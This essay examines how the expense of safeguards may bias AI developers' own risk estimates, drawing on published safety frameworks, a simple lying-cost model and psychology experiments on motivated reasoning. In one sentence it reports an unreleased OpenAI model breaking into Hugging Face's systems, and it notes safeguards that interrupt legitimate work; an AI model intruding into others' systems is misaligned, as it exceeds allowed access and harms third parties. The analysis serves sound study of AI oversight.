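# How the cost of mitigations biases AI developers' own estimates of risk severity

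## How AI developers rate risks and what a high rating obliges them to do

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models for dangerous abilities, and a high result obliges them to add expensive safeguards, delay a release or stop training. This gives them a reason to prefer a low result.

The obligations come from safety frameworks, which developers publish to link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic's announcement of the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026). California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers of the most capable models to publish such frameworks, though Anthropic still describes its own as voluntary.

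A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a filter against misuse, stronger security, a delay or a pause. A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, separate from what to do about it. Mitigation-cost bias occurs when the expense of safeguards lowers that estimate even though the evidence stays the same.

### Probability, severity and residual risk

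*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Suppose that a model without safeguards carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use it for an attack that kills 10,000 people. Multiplying the two gives an expected toll of 10 deaths a year. A 1 in 10 annual chance of an accident that kills 100 people gives the same expected toll, but safety frameworks cover only severe harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

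Now suppose that the developer adds a filter that stops nine in ten such attacks. The chance falls to 1 in 10,000 and the expected toll to one death a year, which is the residual risk. If an assessor had mistakenly put the unfiltered chance at 1 in 10,000, the expected toll would be one death a year without the filter. The filter could then look unnecessary, and the company would save the cost of building it.

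Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If attackers could do the same damage with a competitor's unfiltered model, the marginal risk of the developer's own model may be close to zero, even though somebody is just as likely to misuse it.

Some industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not be more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for such a rule and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

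Developers mostly rate capability as a stand-in for risk. A test can indicate whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work, but not how many people would try to build a weapon or how many victims there would be if one of them succeeded. Anthropic has gone somewhat further with its Risk Reports, introduced in February 2026, which periodically assess the overall risk from its models. It states the main claims in words rather than numbers. For instance, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend) as "low".

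Koessler and colleagues also warned that limits on estimated risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Capability thresholds create the same incentive, because a finding that a model has crossed one triggers the same expense. Capability test results are probably harder to skew, though not impossible, since other people can repeat a test, while the likelihood of a terrorist attack is largely a matter of judgement. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway in such cases.

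### From threat scenario to sign-off

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks follow much the same sequence. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the steps most plainly. Anthropic replaced that version with a redesigned policy in February 2026, and the current text is version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

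**Threat scenario.** Staff first describe how a model's ability could lead to severe harm. For example, a person with basic technical training might use the model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI tracks three areas this way: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria, and handles it under other policies.

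**Capability tests.** OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available tools to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. They treat the result as a lower bound, since better techniques may appear later. They run automated tests first, each with a score set in advance that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. If the company wants more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.

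**Comparison with the threshold.** OpenAI's staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The scores alone don't determine whether a model has reached the threshold, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

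OpenAI uses two levels. High means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical means that it creates an unprecedented route to such harm.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat | Help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completion of the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
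| Cybersecurity | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or new attack strategies carried out from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | The equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by sustained progress at five times the 2024 pace |
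| What OpenAI must do | Strong security controls; for biology and cybersecurity, also safeguards against misuse before outside release | Safeguards during development as well; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards |

Anthropic grouped its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The baseline, ASL-2, required security that could stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required defences that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. The ASL-3 security standard covered criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state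 programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Protection against those programmes belonged to ASL-4, which the company never fully defined.

Anthropic began applying ASL-3 safeguards to relevant models in May 2025. In its current policy, it uses ASL levels only to describe safeguards already in place. For more capable models, it describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make, rather than prescribing a fixed list of controls.

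At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the Capabilities Report and a second report on the planned safeguards, judges how much risk would remain with those safeguards in place, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

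At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for training and release. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees. Both must approve the report if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed. At either company, then, the chief executive usually has the final say on both how dangerous a model is and whether to bear the cost of treating it as dangerous.

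### What a high rating can cost

Filters and monitors take work to build and computing power to run. Many are AI models themselves, which have to read what the main model reads and writes. The ASL-3 plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 and kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) had four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to newly found ways around the filters. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that one kind of monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the computing power spent on running the monitored models. That estimate concerns training and evaluation inside the company, it varies a good deal between workloads, and OpenAI did not convert it into money.

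Safeguards also burden customers when they block harmless work. Before OpenAI released Astra, the first model that it rated Critical, it expected the safeguards to "create more friction than we ultimately intend". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that the system might interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones with no apparent connection to cybersecurity, but gives no rate for these false alarms. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing their own vulnerabilities. The harm therefore goes beyond lost revenue. A filter that stops attackers can also delay defenders, and a developer has a legitimate reason to consider that when it chooses a safeguard.

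Security becomes much more expensive as the expected attacker becomes stronger. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. In 2026, Anthropic said it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at "reasonable costs", but it didn't give a sum.

Beyond that level, Anthropic refers to a scale from RAND, an American research institute. It associates security level 4 (SL4) with protection that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND, as Anthropic quotes it, called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in creating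 new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. It does not promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations on its own. A developer that rated a model at one of these thresholds and followed the recommendation would have to spend far more on security than ASL-3 requires.

The length of a delay is easier to establish than its cost. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also held back its largest planned reinforcement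 learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no total. The rating cannot account for all of the cost and delay, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI released Astra with a *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

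A company could lose its place among the leading developers during a longer halt. At the Critical level, OpenAI must stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards, however long that takes. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause training any model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Developers also hold models back at their own discretion. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

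Neither framework contains an estimate of what a company would lose if it stopped while its rivals continued. Anthropic argues that the public could lose as well, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. That may be right, but it also gives a company a public-spirited reason to avoid the most expensive rating, and outsiders would struggle to tell that reason from a commercial one.

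## When cost may enter a risk judgement and when it distorts it

A developer can consider the price of a safeguard when deciding what to do without being biased. Mitigation-cost bias concerns only the risk estimate. It is present if, on the same evidence, a developer gives a lower estimate when the mitigation that a higher estimate would require is more expensive. Suppose two companies have identical models and test results. One could meet the required security standard for $50 million, while the other would need $500 million because its data centres are older. If the second company reports a lower chance of misuse because of the larger bill, its estimate is biased.

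Both estimates must describe the same risk, because a company that installs an expensive filter can honestly report a lower residual risk. Under this definition, bias depends on what caused an estimate, not on its accuracy. An assessor who habitually exaggerates risk could become more accurate under pressure from costs and still be biased.

The bias may be strategic under-reporting, where someone knowingly states a lower risk than they believe in order to avoid a cost. It may also be motivated reasoning, where someone weighs the evidence unevenly to reach the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside assessment of AI developers, describes a "structural conflict of interest" in companies that judge their own models, with pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model too early. It also attributes poor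 estimates to developers' limited ability to foresee the risks of what they build, so a low rating can be wrong without being biased.

### Legitimate uses of cost

People may properly consider cost when they decide whether a risk is worth reducing, how much testing to do, and how much evidence to require before they act.

Suppose that misuse of a model would do $10 billion of damage and that a safeguard would prevent it entirely. On a simple comparison of expected losses, the safeguard is worth buying if the probability of misuse times $10 billion exceeds its price. The probability must therefore be above 0.5% if the safeguard costs $50 million, and above 5% if it costs $500 million. A company that puts the probability at 2% should buy the safeguard at the lower price and can reasonably decline it at the higher one without changing its estimate, provided that the $10 billion covers the harm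 to everybody and not only the company's own losses.

Testing also costs money. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) reports that a two-year cancer study of 200 rats, in research on the toxic pollutant dioxin, cost roughly $3 million. Larger groups of animals would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. A laboratory may reasonably decide that it cannot afford them, but it then has to accept a less certain result. If a dose gave cancer to one rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would contain no such case about 60% of the time. A laboratory that treated the absence of cases as proof of safety would be letting its small budget lower its estimate of the risk. An AI developer could make the same mistake by cutting a laboratory trial short and then reporting that it had found no sign of danger.

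The demand for evidence is more contentious. The classic argument comes from Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never fully verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. He also wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they detonated the first atomic bomb. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965.

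Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people act on them, rather than accept or reject hypotheses. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children, even though the probability that it contains dangerous virus is the same. A scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe could not serve both the doctor and the vet, but if the scientist reports a probability, each can weigh the consequences separately. On this view, the question of how much evidence to demand becomes whether the risk is worth reducing.

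Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his account did not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

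Douglas raised a more practical objection. Scientists take inductive risks well before they report a result, when they choose a method and classify and interpret their data. Policymakers never see most of these choices, so they cannot weigh the consequences themselves. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. Other pathologists later re-examined the liver slides twice and counted different numbers of tumours. The second time, seven experts disagreed about how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority vote. Classifying every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer and may endanger the public, while classifying them all as tumours may burden industry with unnecessary rules. Reporting a probability does not remove the problem, because the probability depends on the tumour count.

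In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that scientists may use values to decide how much evidence a claim needs, but not as a substitute for evidence. When a slide is unclear, the pathologist may consider the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a slide plainly shows a tumour, the cost of regulation is no reason to overlook it.

*Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (MacGillivray, 2019) defends a position closer to Jeffrey's. When assessors are unsure which method is right, they can use several models, show how the result changes with each assumption, and indicate how much they expect new data to change their figures. Decision-makers can then include the costs in an explicit analysis. That would have worked reasonably well for the rat livers, since the pathologists could have published one count with the borderline growths and another without them.

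Keeping value judgements out of a risk estimate is harder when the reader wants a yes or a no. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion that scientists must make value judgements, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which they must report their results. AI safety frameworks also require a particular form. OpenAI's staff eventually have to say whether a model has reached the High threshold, and they cannot give a probability instead. They therefore probably cannot avoid some judgement about which mistake would be worse.

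A developer can still state that judgement separately from its risk estimate. Suppose it reports a 15% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon, and adds that it will not pay for the safeguard below 20%. Outsiders may think 20% is reckless, but they can dispute it. If the developer reports 5% instead, it hides the same preference inside the estimate. Settling the burden of proof before the results come in also helps, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did by placing the burden on the claim that a model was below a threshold. A developer that invokes inductive risk also has to count both the money it would waste on an unnecessary safeguard and the harm to people if a necessary one is missing.

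### A simple model of under-reporting

Economists have studied people who gain by misreporting what they know but also face lying costs. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists several sources of these costs: penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying figures, and a dislike of lying itself. He assumes that each further step from the truth adds a larger cost than the one before. The same assumption gives a simple model of a risk assessor.

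The assessor believes the probability of a dangerous capability is p and reports it as r. Distorting the report carries a penalty of (k/2)(r − p)², which is heavier when k is larger. If the report is at or above a threshold t, the company has to pay C for mitigation, and the assessor minds this cost as much as the company does.

If p is below t, the assessor reports p and pays nothing. If p is at or above t, an honest report costs C. The best dishonest report is just under t, since a lower one would add to the distortion without saving any more money. It costs about (k/2)(p − t)². The assessor therefore reports just under the threshold whenever

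(k/2)(p − t)² < C, which is the same as p − t < √(2C/k).

In an illustrative case, the threshold is 10% and k is 20,000, with money in millions of dollars. A distortion of one percentage point then costs $1 million, and a distortion of ten points costs $100 million. If mitigation costs $50 million, √(2C/k) is 0.071, and the assessor hides any belief from 10% up to 17.1%. If it costs $500 million, the hidden range extends to 32.4%. A tenfold increase in cost roughly triples the width of the range, because the width grows with the square root of the cost. Narrowing the range to one percentage point at $500 million would require a penalty k 500 times as large.

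Now suppose there is no threshold and the company pays c times the reported probability r, so a report of 10% costs a tenth of c. The assessor minimises cr + (k/2)(r − p)². The minimum is at r = p − c/k, or at zero if p is smaller than c/k. With c at $500 million, every report above zero is 2.5 percentage points too low.

| Belief | Report if crossing 10% costs $50m | Report if crossing 10% costs $500m | Report under a gradual charge, c = $500m |
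|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 8% | 5.5% |
| 15% | Just under 10% | Just under 10% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 25% | Just under 10% | 22.5% |
| 35% | 35% | 35% | 32.5% |

The bias is clearest when the assessor's own estimate is 25%. The evidence is the same in both threshold columns, but the assessor reports 25% when mitigation is cheaper and under 10% when it is more expensive. An assessor whose estimate is 35% reports it truthfully, because the lie would have to be too large. In this model, expensive mitigation mostly leads assessors to understate the risk of moderately dangerous models, not the most dangerous ones.

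A reader who knows c and k can correct a report made under the gradual charge by adding 2.5 points. That kind of correction is impossible for a report of just under 10%, because the underlying belief could be anything up to 32.4%. But a gradual charge helps only if it is also fairly shallow. In this example, the gradual charge for a report of 10% is only $50 million. If it were $500 million, c would be $5 billion, reports would be 25 points too low, and every belief below 25% would be reported as zero.

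The model assumes an assessor who knows p exactly and lies on purpose. Someone engaged in motivated reasoning doesn't calculate whether to lie, and may sincerely believe the lower estimate they report. One could treat k as a measure of how hard it is to argue oneself out of the evidence, but then there would be no reason to expect a sharp cutoff at 17.1% or 32.4%. The model also leaves out the company's own losses if an attack happens, which would give it a reason to be honest, and doesn't account for AI developers writing their own thresholds.

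It also leaves out readers who expect exaggeration and discount it. Kartik's full model includes such readers, so a person who told the truth would seem worse than they were. They exaggerate to avoid this, even though exaggerating has a downside for them and doesn't systematically deceive anyone. An honest AI developer could face a similar problem. If regulators treated every reported risk of 9% as really 25%, a developer that sincerely believed 9% would have a reason to report less.

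### Estimators who gain from a high rating

The direction of a forecaster's bias depends on which decision benefits them. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain exceeds some threshold. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may receive a small kickback, which is a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. A relative of someone who sold ice cream in the park would have a reason to understate it.

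The reporting model works the same way if the assessor gains G from the mitigation. An assessor whose belief p is below the threshold t now reports t whenever t − p is less than √(2G/k). With the earlier numbers and a gain of $50 million, an assessor with any belief between 2.9% and 10% would report 10%. With a gain of $500 million, even an assessor who thought the danger was zero would report 10%, because the lie would cost only $100 million. A firm that sells security to AI developers or a safety team whose budget depends on the rating could be in this position. Armed forces that want a new weapon have a comparable reason to inflate the threat it would counter.

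Not having to pay for a safeguard doesn't by itself make an outside assessor independent. When a developer and its critics disagree about a risk, either side's estimate may be distorted.

Boutilier's remedy is to pay forecasters for accuracy and deduct whatever they gain from the decision. This removes the reason to lie, but the mayor has to know how large the gain is. If she knows it only to within an amount δ, then under one version of the scheme the forecast can differ from the forecaster's belief by at most √(2δ/m), where m measures how sharply the pay falls with inaccuracy. This bound has the same form as the hidden range in the reporting model. The remedy may be of little use for catastrophic risks, because an AI developer may wait decades to learn whether a 1-in-1,000 estimate was accurate, whereas the mayor will know by the weekend whether it rained.

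### Four tests for the bias

Outsiders cannot observe what an assessor believes, but they can look for patterns that mitigation-cost bias would produce.

When parties rate the same risk from the same evidence, those that would pay more for mitigation should not give systematically lower ratings. Banks provide data for checking this, because several of them may lend to the same company and rate it separately. The dioxin slides are a smaller example. Douglas gives the number of female rats with liver tumours in each of the three readings, so one can calculate how much more common tumours were at the middle dose than in rats given no dioxin.

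| Reading | Rats without dioxin | Rats at the middle dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, by Dow Chemical | 9 of 86 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 points |
| 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 16 of 86 (19%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 35 points |
| 1990, for the paper industry | 2 of 86 (2%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 16 points |

The agency's reviewer found the most tumours and the industry's reviewers found the fewest, as one would expect if costs had influenced them. But the agency's reviewer also found more tumours in the rats that received no dioxin, and adjusting for that shrinks the gap with Dow to about five points. The 1990 team used new categories for liver abnormalities, which could account for much of its lower count. The comparison would have been fairer if both sides had used the same categories without knowing who was paying. Even then, it would have been difficult to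 hide which rats had received the higher doses, because their livers showed other signs of poisoning.

If a company gives many risks a 5% chance and 15% of them materialise, its estimates are too low. The cost of mitigation may have biased them, but ignorance could produce the same shortfall. Larger errors where mitigation was more expensive would suggest that cost played a part. This comparison is almost useless for estimates of rare disasters, because even a badly wrong estimate would usually go undetected. If the true chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of a century without one would be about 90%. At 1 in 10,000 a year, it would be 99%. Claims about capability are easier to check, because users may discover within weeks that a model can do something its developer had thought unlikely.

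**Ratings bunched just under a threshold** may be a sign that cost has distorted them. In the reporting model, if crossing a 10% threshold cost $500 million, many reports would cluster just below 10% and none would fall between 10% and 32.4%. Boutilier also finds that the incentive to misreport is greatest at the points where a decision changes. He notes that a decision-maker can weaken this incentive, but not remove it, by keeping the threshold secret. AI developers publish their thresholds, but the wording leaves room for interpretation and they issue only a handful of ratings each year, so a cluster would be hard to see. Bunching can also be innocent, because a company that adds safeguards until its residual risk is just under the limit has done what the limit requires. Bunching is therefore more informative in ratings of a model without its safeguards.

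A developer may discover that a test was flawed only after a model has done alarmingly well on it. The flaw may be real, but it matters whether the company would have looked for it if the model had done badly. A change of method is easier to defend if the company proposed it before seeing the results, or if it also applies the new method to earlier models whose ratings would rise. The dioxin case is ambiguous on this point too. The paper industry's rereading of the rat liver slides was prompted by new categories that scientists had adopted some years earlier, in the mid-1980s. But the industry chose to pay for the rereading, and Maine relaxed its dioxin standard based on the result.

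## Experiments on people who dislike the remedy

An assessor can understate a risk without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of a model and five of them point to danger. Careful checking would find faults in two of the five alarming results and two of the five reassuring ones. An assessor who checks all ten discards four and is left with three alarming results out of six, or 50%. An assessor who hopes to avoid an expensive safeguard may check only the alarming results, which leaves three out of eight, or 38%, even though both discarded tests were faulty.

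Memory can bias an estimate in the same way. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, explain that people who have argued for a position recall the arguments for it more easily, and that these arguments then influence them, largely without their awareness, when they try to be neutral. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing.

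### Solution aversion

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed the idea in *Solution Aversion* to explain why Republicans were more sceptical of climate science than Democrats. They suspected that many Republicans objected mainly to the remedies.

Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that people who believed more strongly in climate change were more likely to support a climate policy, whichever party they favoured. But surveys can't show whether doubts about warming lead people to oppose the policy or result from that opposition.

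Campbell and Kay therefore kept the forecast the same and varied the remedy. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century and then evaluated a policy to address the warming. Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market, for instance through green technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

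Three of the paper's four studies were experiments, on climate change, air pollution and crime. In the crime experiment, it was liberals who disliked the remedy. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws than when it was tighter ones.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. Even if half of the largest sample had been Republicans, only about 47 Republicans would have read each version of the climate text. With groups of that size, the real gap could plausibly be from about 15 to 50 percentage points.

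Later experiments give partial support. In September 2020, 438 Americans watched a video about COVID-19 that emphasised either government regulation or market competition. Both videos ended with the same expert forecasts of 280,000 American deaths by the end of the year if people followed public-health guidelines and 480,000 if they did not. The remedy affected estimates in two of four comparisons. Conservatives gave higher estimates after the free-market video only for the scenario in which people followed the guidelines, and strong supporters of free markets did so only for the scenario in which people did not.

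In four more experiments, reported in *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) paired politically neutral issues with liberal or conservative remedies, and the issues became polarised. People played down a problem when they disliked the remedy and exaggerated it when they liked the remedy. The paper calls the second effect solution attraction. It would lead people to overrate a risk without realising it, as a forecaster who gains from a high rating might do deliberately. But the evidence is not fully independent, because Campbell and Kay also wrote the original paper, and the new experiments measured how important or worrying people found an issue, not how likely they thought a harm was.

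Distrust could produce the same results without any motivated reasoning. A reader might initially give a warming forecast a 40% chance of being right. If the source would publish the forecast only if it were right, the reader should be certain of it once it is published. But if the source wants a carbon tax and would publish the forecast half the time even if it were wrong, the reader should put the chance at only 57%. A reader who suspects exaggeration because they distrust the proposal may therefore be making a reasonable judgement about the source. The proposal is a clue to the source's motives, so the evidence isn't quite the same when the proposal differs. Some people may also reject a forecast in a survey to register their opposition to the tax.

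The same ambiguity could arise inside an AI company. If a safety team has asked for a delay after every test, an engineer might discount its next warning because the delay is unwelcome, or because the problems it warned about before did not occur. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling participants that someone else wrote the forecast before the researchers chose the remedy at random.

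### Estimates by people who take a side

Experiments on lawsuits largely avoid the problem of distrust, because both sides read the same documents and nobody proposes a remedy. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used a case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Participants took the role of plaintiff or defendant, read the same 27 pages of evidence and earned a reward if they guessed close to what a judge had awarded. In earlier experiments of this kind, plaintiffs guessed almost twice as much as defendants on average.

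When participants learn their role seems to matter. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a 1995 version of the experiment in which some participants learned their side before they read the evidence and others only after they had guessed the award. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made. As expected, pairs who knew their roles from the start reached fewer settlements.

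Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their role early again reached fewer settlements, and their uneven weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole reduction. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis that included the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless consider the replication a success. Their result supports the proposed mechanism more strongly than the original effect size.

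The bias may outlast the motive for it. Spamann (2024) found that law students acting as advocates became biased after 40 minutes or less with a case. Spamann prefers the name "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning", because earlier research suggests that the bias persists after people give up the role and have nothing left to gain. On this account, people fit the evidence into one consistent story, and their role determines which story they start with. *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people investigated a case of student cheating on behalf of either the university or the student. The assigned side biased their judgement even though they were told to be fair and objective. If the same thing happens at AI companies, an evaluator who has spent months preparing a model for release could remain biased after moving to a team with no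 stake in it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman ran an experiment closer to professional risk assessment, giving 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical accounting problems without clear answers. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The auditors may have been unusually careful, because the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had closed after a criminal conviction.

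The other two experiments tested whether people believed their biased estimates. In each, 112 paid volunteers worked in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter their own valuations. They were told to be as impartial as possible, and they earned $3 if their valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million at which a panel of professors had valued the company.

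| | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: average private valuation | $9.8m | $17.6m |
| Second experiment: effect agents thought their role had | $0.13m lower | $0.89m higher |
| Third experiment: average private valuation | $11.3m | $16.5m |
| Third experiment: effect agents thought their role had | $0.61m lower | $1.14m higher |

The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. In the third experiment, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25% were right. This suggests that most of them sincerely believed what they reported, although $3 was a small reward for accuracy. The agents had also seen their clients' valuations, which could have influenced them even if they had not taken sides. But in the second experiment, the two groups of agents still differed after Moore and colleagues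 took those valuations into account.

Financial incentives had surprisingly little effect on the agents' bias in the second experiment. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for further business from the client, but their private valuations were about equally biased. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to a client mattered more than pay.

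That result is evidence against the claim that expensive mitigation lowers risk estimates, since the claim implies that a larger expense should have a larger effect. But the experiment was a weak test, because the sums were only a few dollars and each combination of side and payment had only about nine agents. Campbell and Kay changed the kind of remedy rather than its price. These experiments are therefore better evidence that a person's side or politics can bias an estimate than that a more expensive remedy increases the bias.

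### Workers who choose to feel safe

*The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (Akerlof and Dickens, 1982) offers a theory of why the price would matter. In the theory, workers in a dangerous job dislike being afraid and can partly choose what they believe. Believing that the job is safe spares them the fear, but it may later lead them to refuse to buy protective equipment that would have been worth the money.

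A simplified version has two periods. In each, a worker faces a 1% chance of an accident that would cost $100,000, an expected loss of $1,000. A worker who believes the full 1% also suffers $500 worth of fear per period, and a weaker belief causes proportionally less. Equipment that removes the danger and the fear goes on sale in the second period. The worker chooses a belief at the start and keeps it.

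If the equipment costs $600, the worker will buy it only if the expected loss and the fear together seem to be at least $600. A belief of 0.4% is just enough, since it makes the expected loss seem to be $400 and causes $200 of fear. Holding that belief costs $200 in the first period and leads the worker to spend $600 in the second, a total of $800. A worker who believes the job is perfectly safe has no fear and buys nothing, but still faces the real expected loss of $1,000 in the second period. The worker is better off accepting some of the danger and buying the equipment. (The expected loss in the first period is the same either way.)

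If the equipment costs $800, the worker would need to believe in a risk of 0.53% to buy it, and that belief would cause $267 of fear in the first period. The total of $1,067 exceeds the $1,000 expected loss, so the worker chooses to believe that the job is safe. The danger and the evidence are the same, but the belief has fallen from 0.4% to zero because the equipment costs $200 more. The worker stops buying the equipment once its price passes $750, although it would prevent an expected loss of $1,000. Akerlof and Dickens use this kind of underspending to argue for safety legislation.

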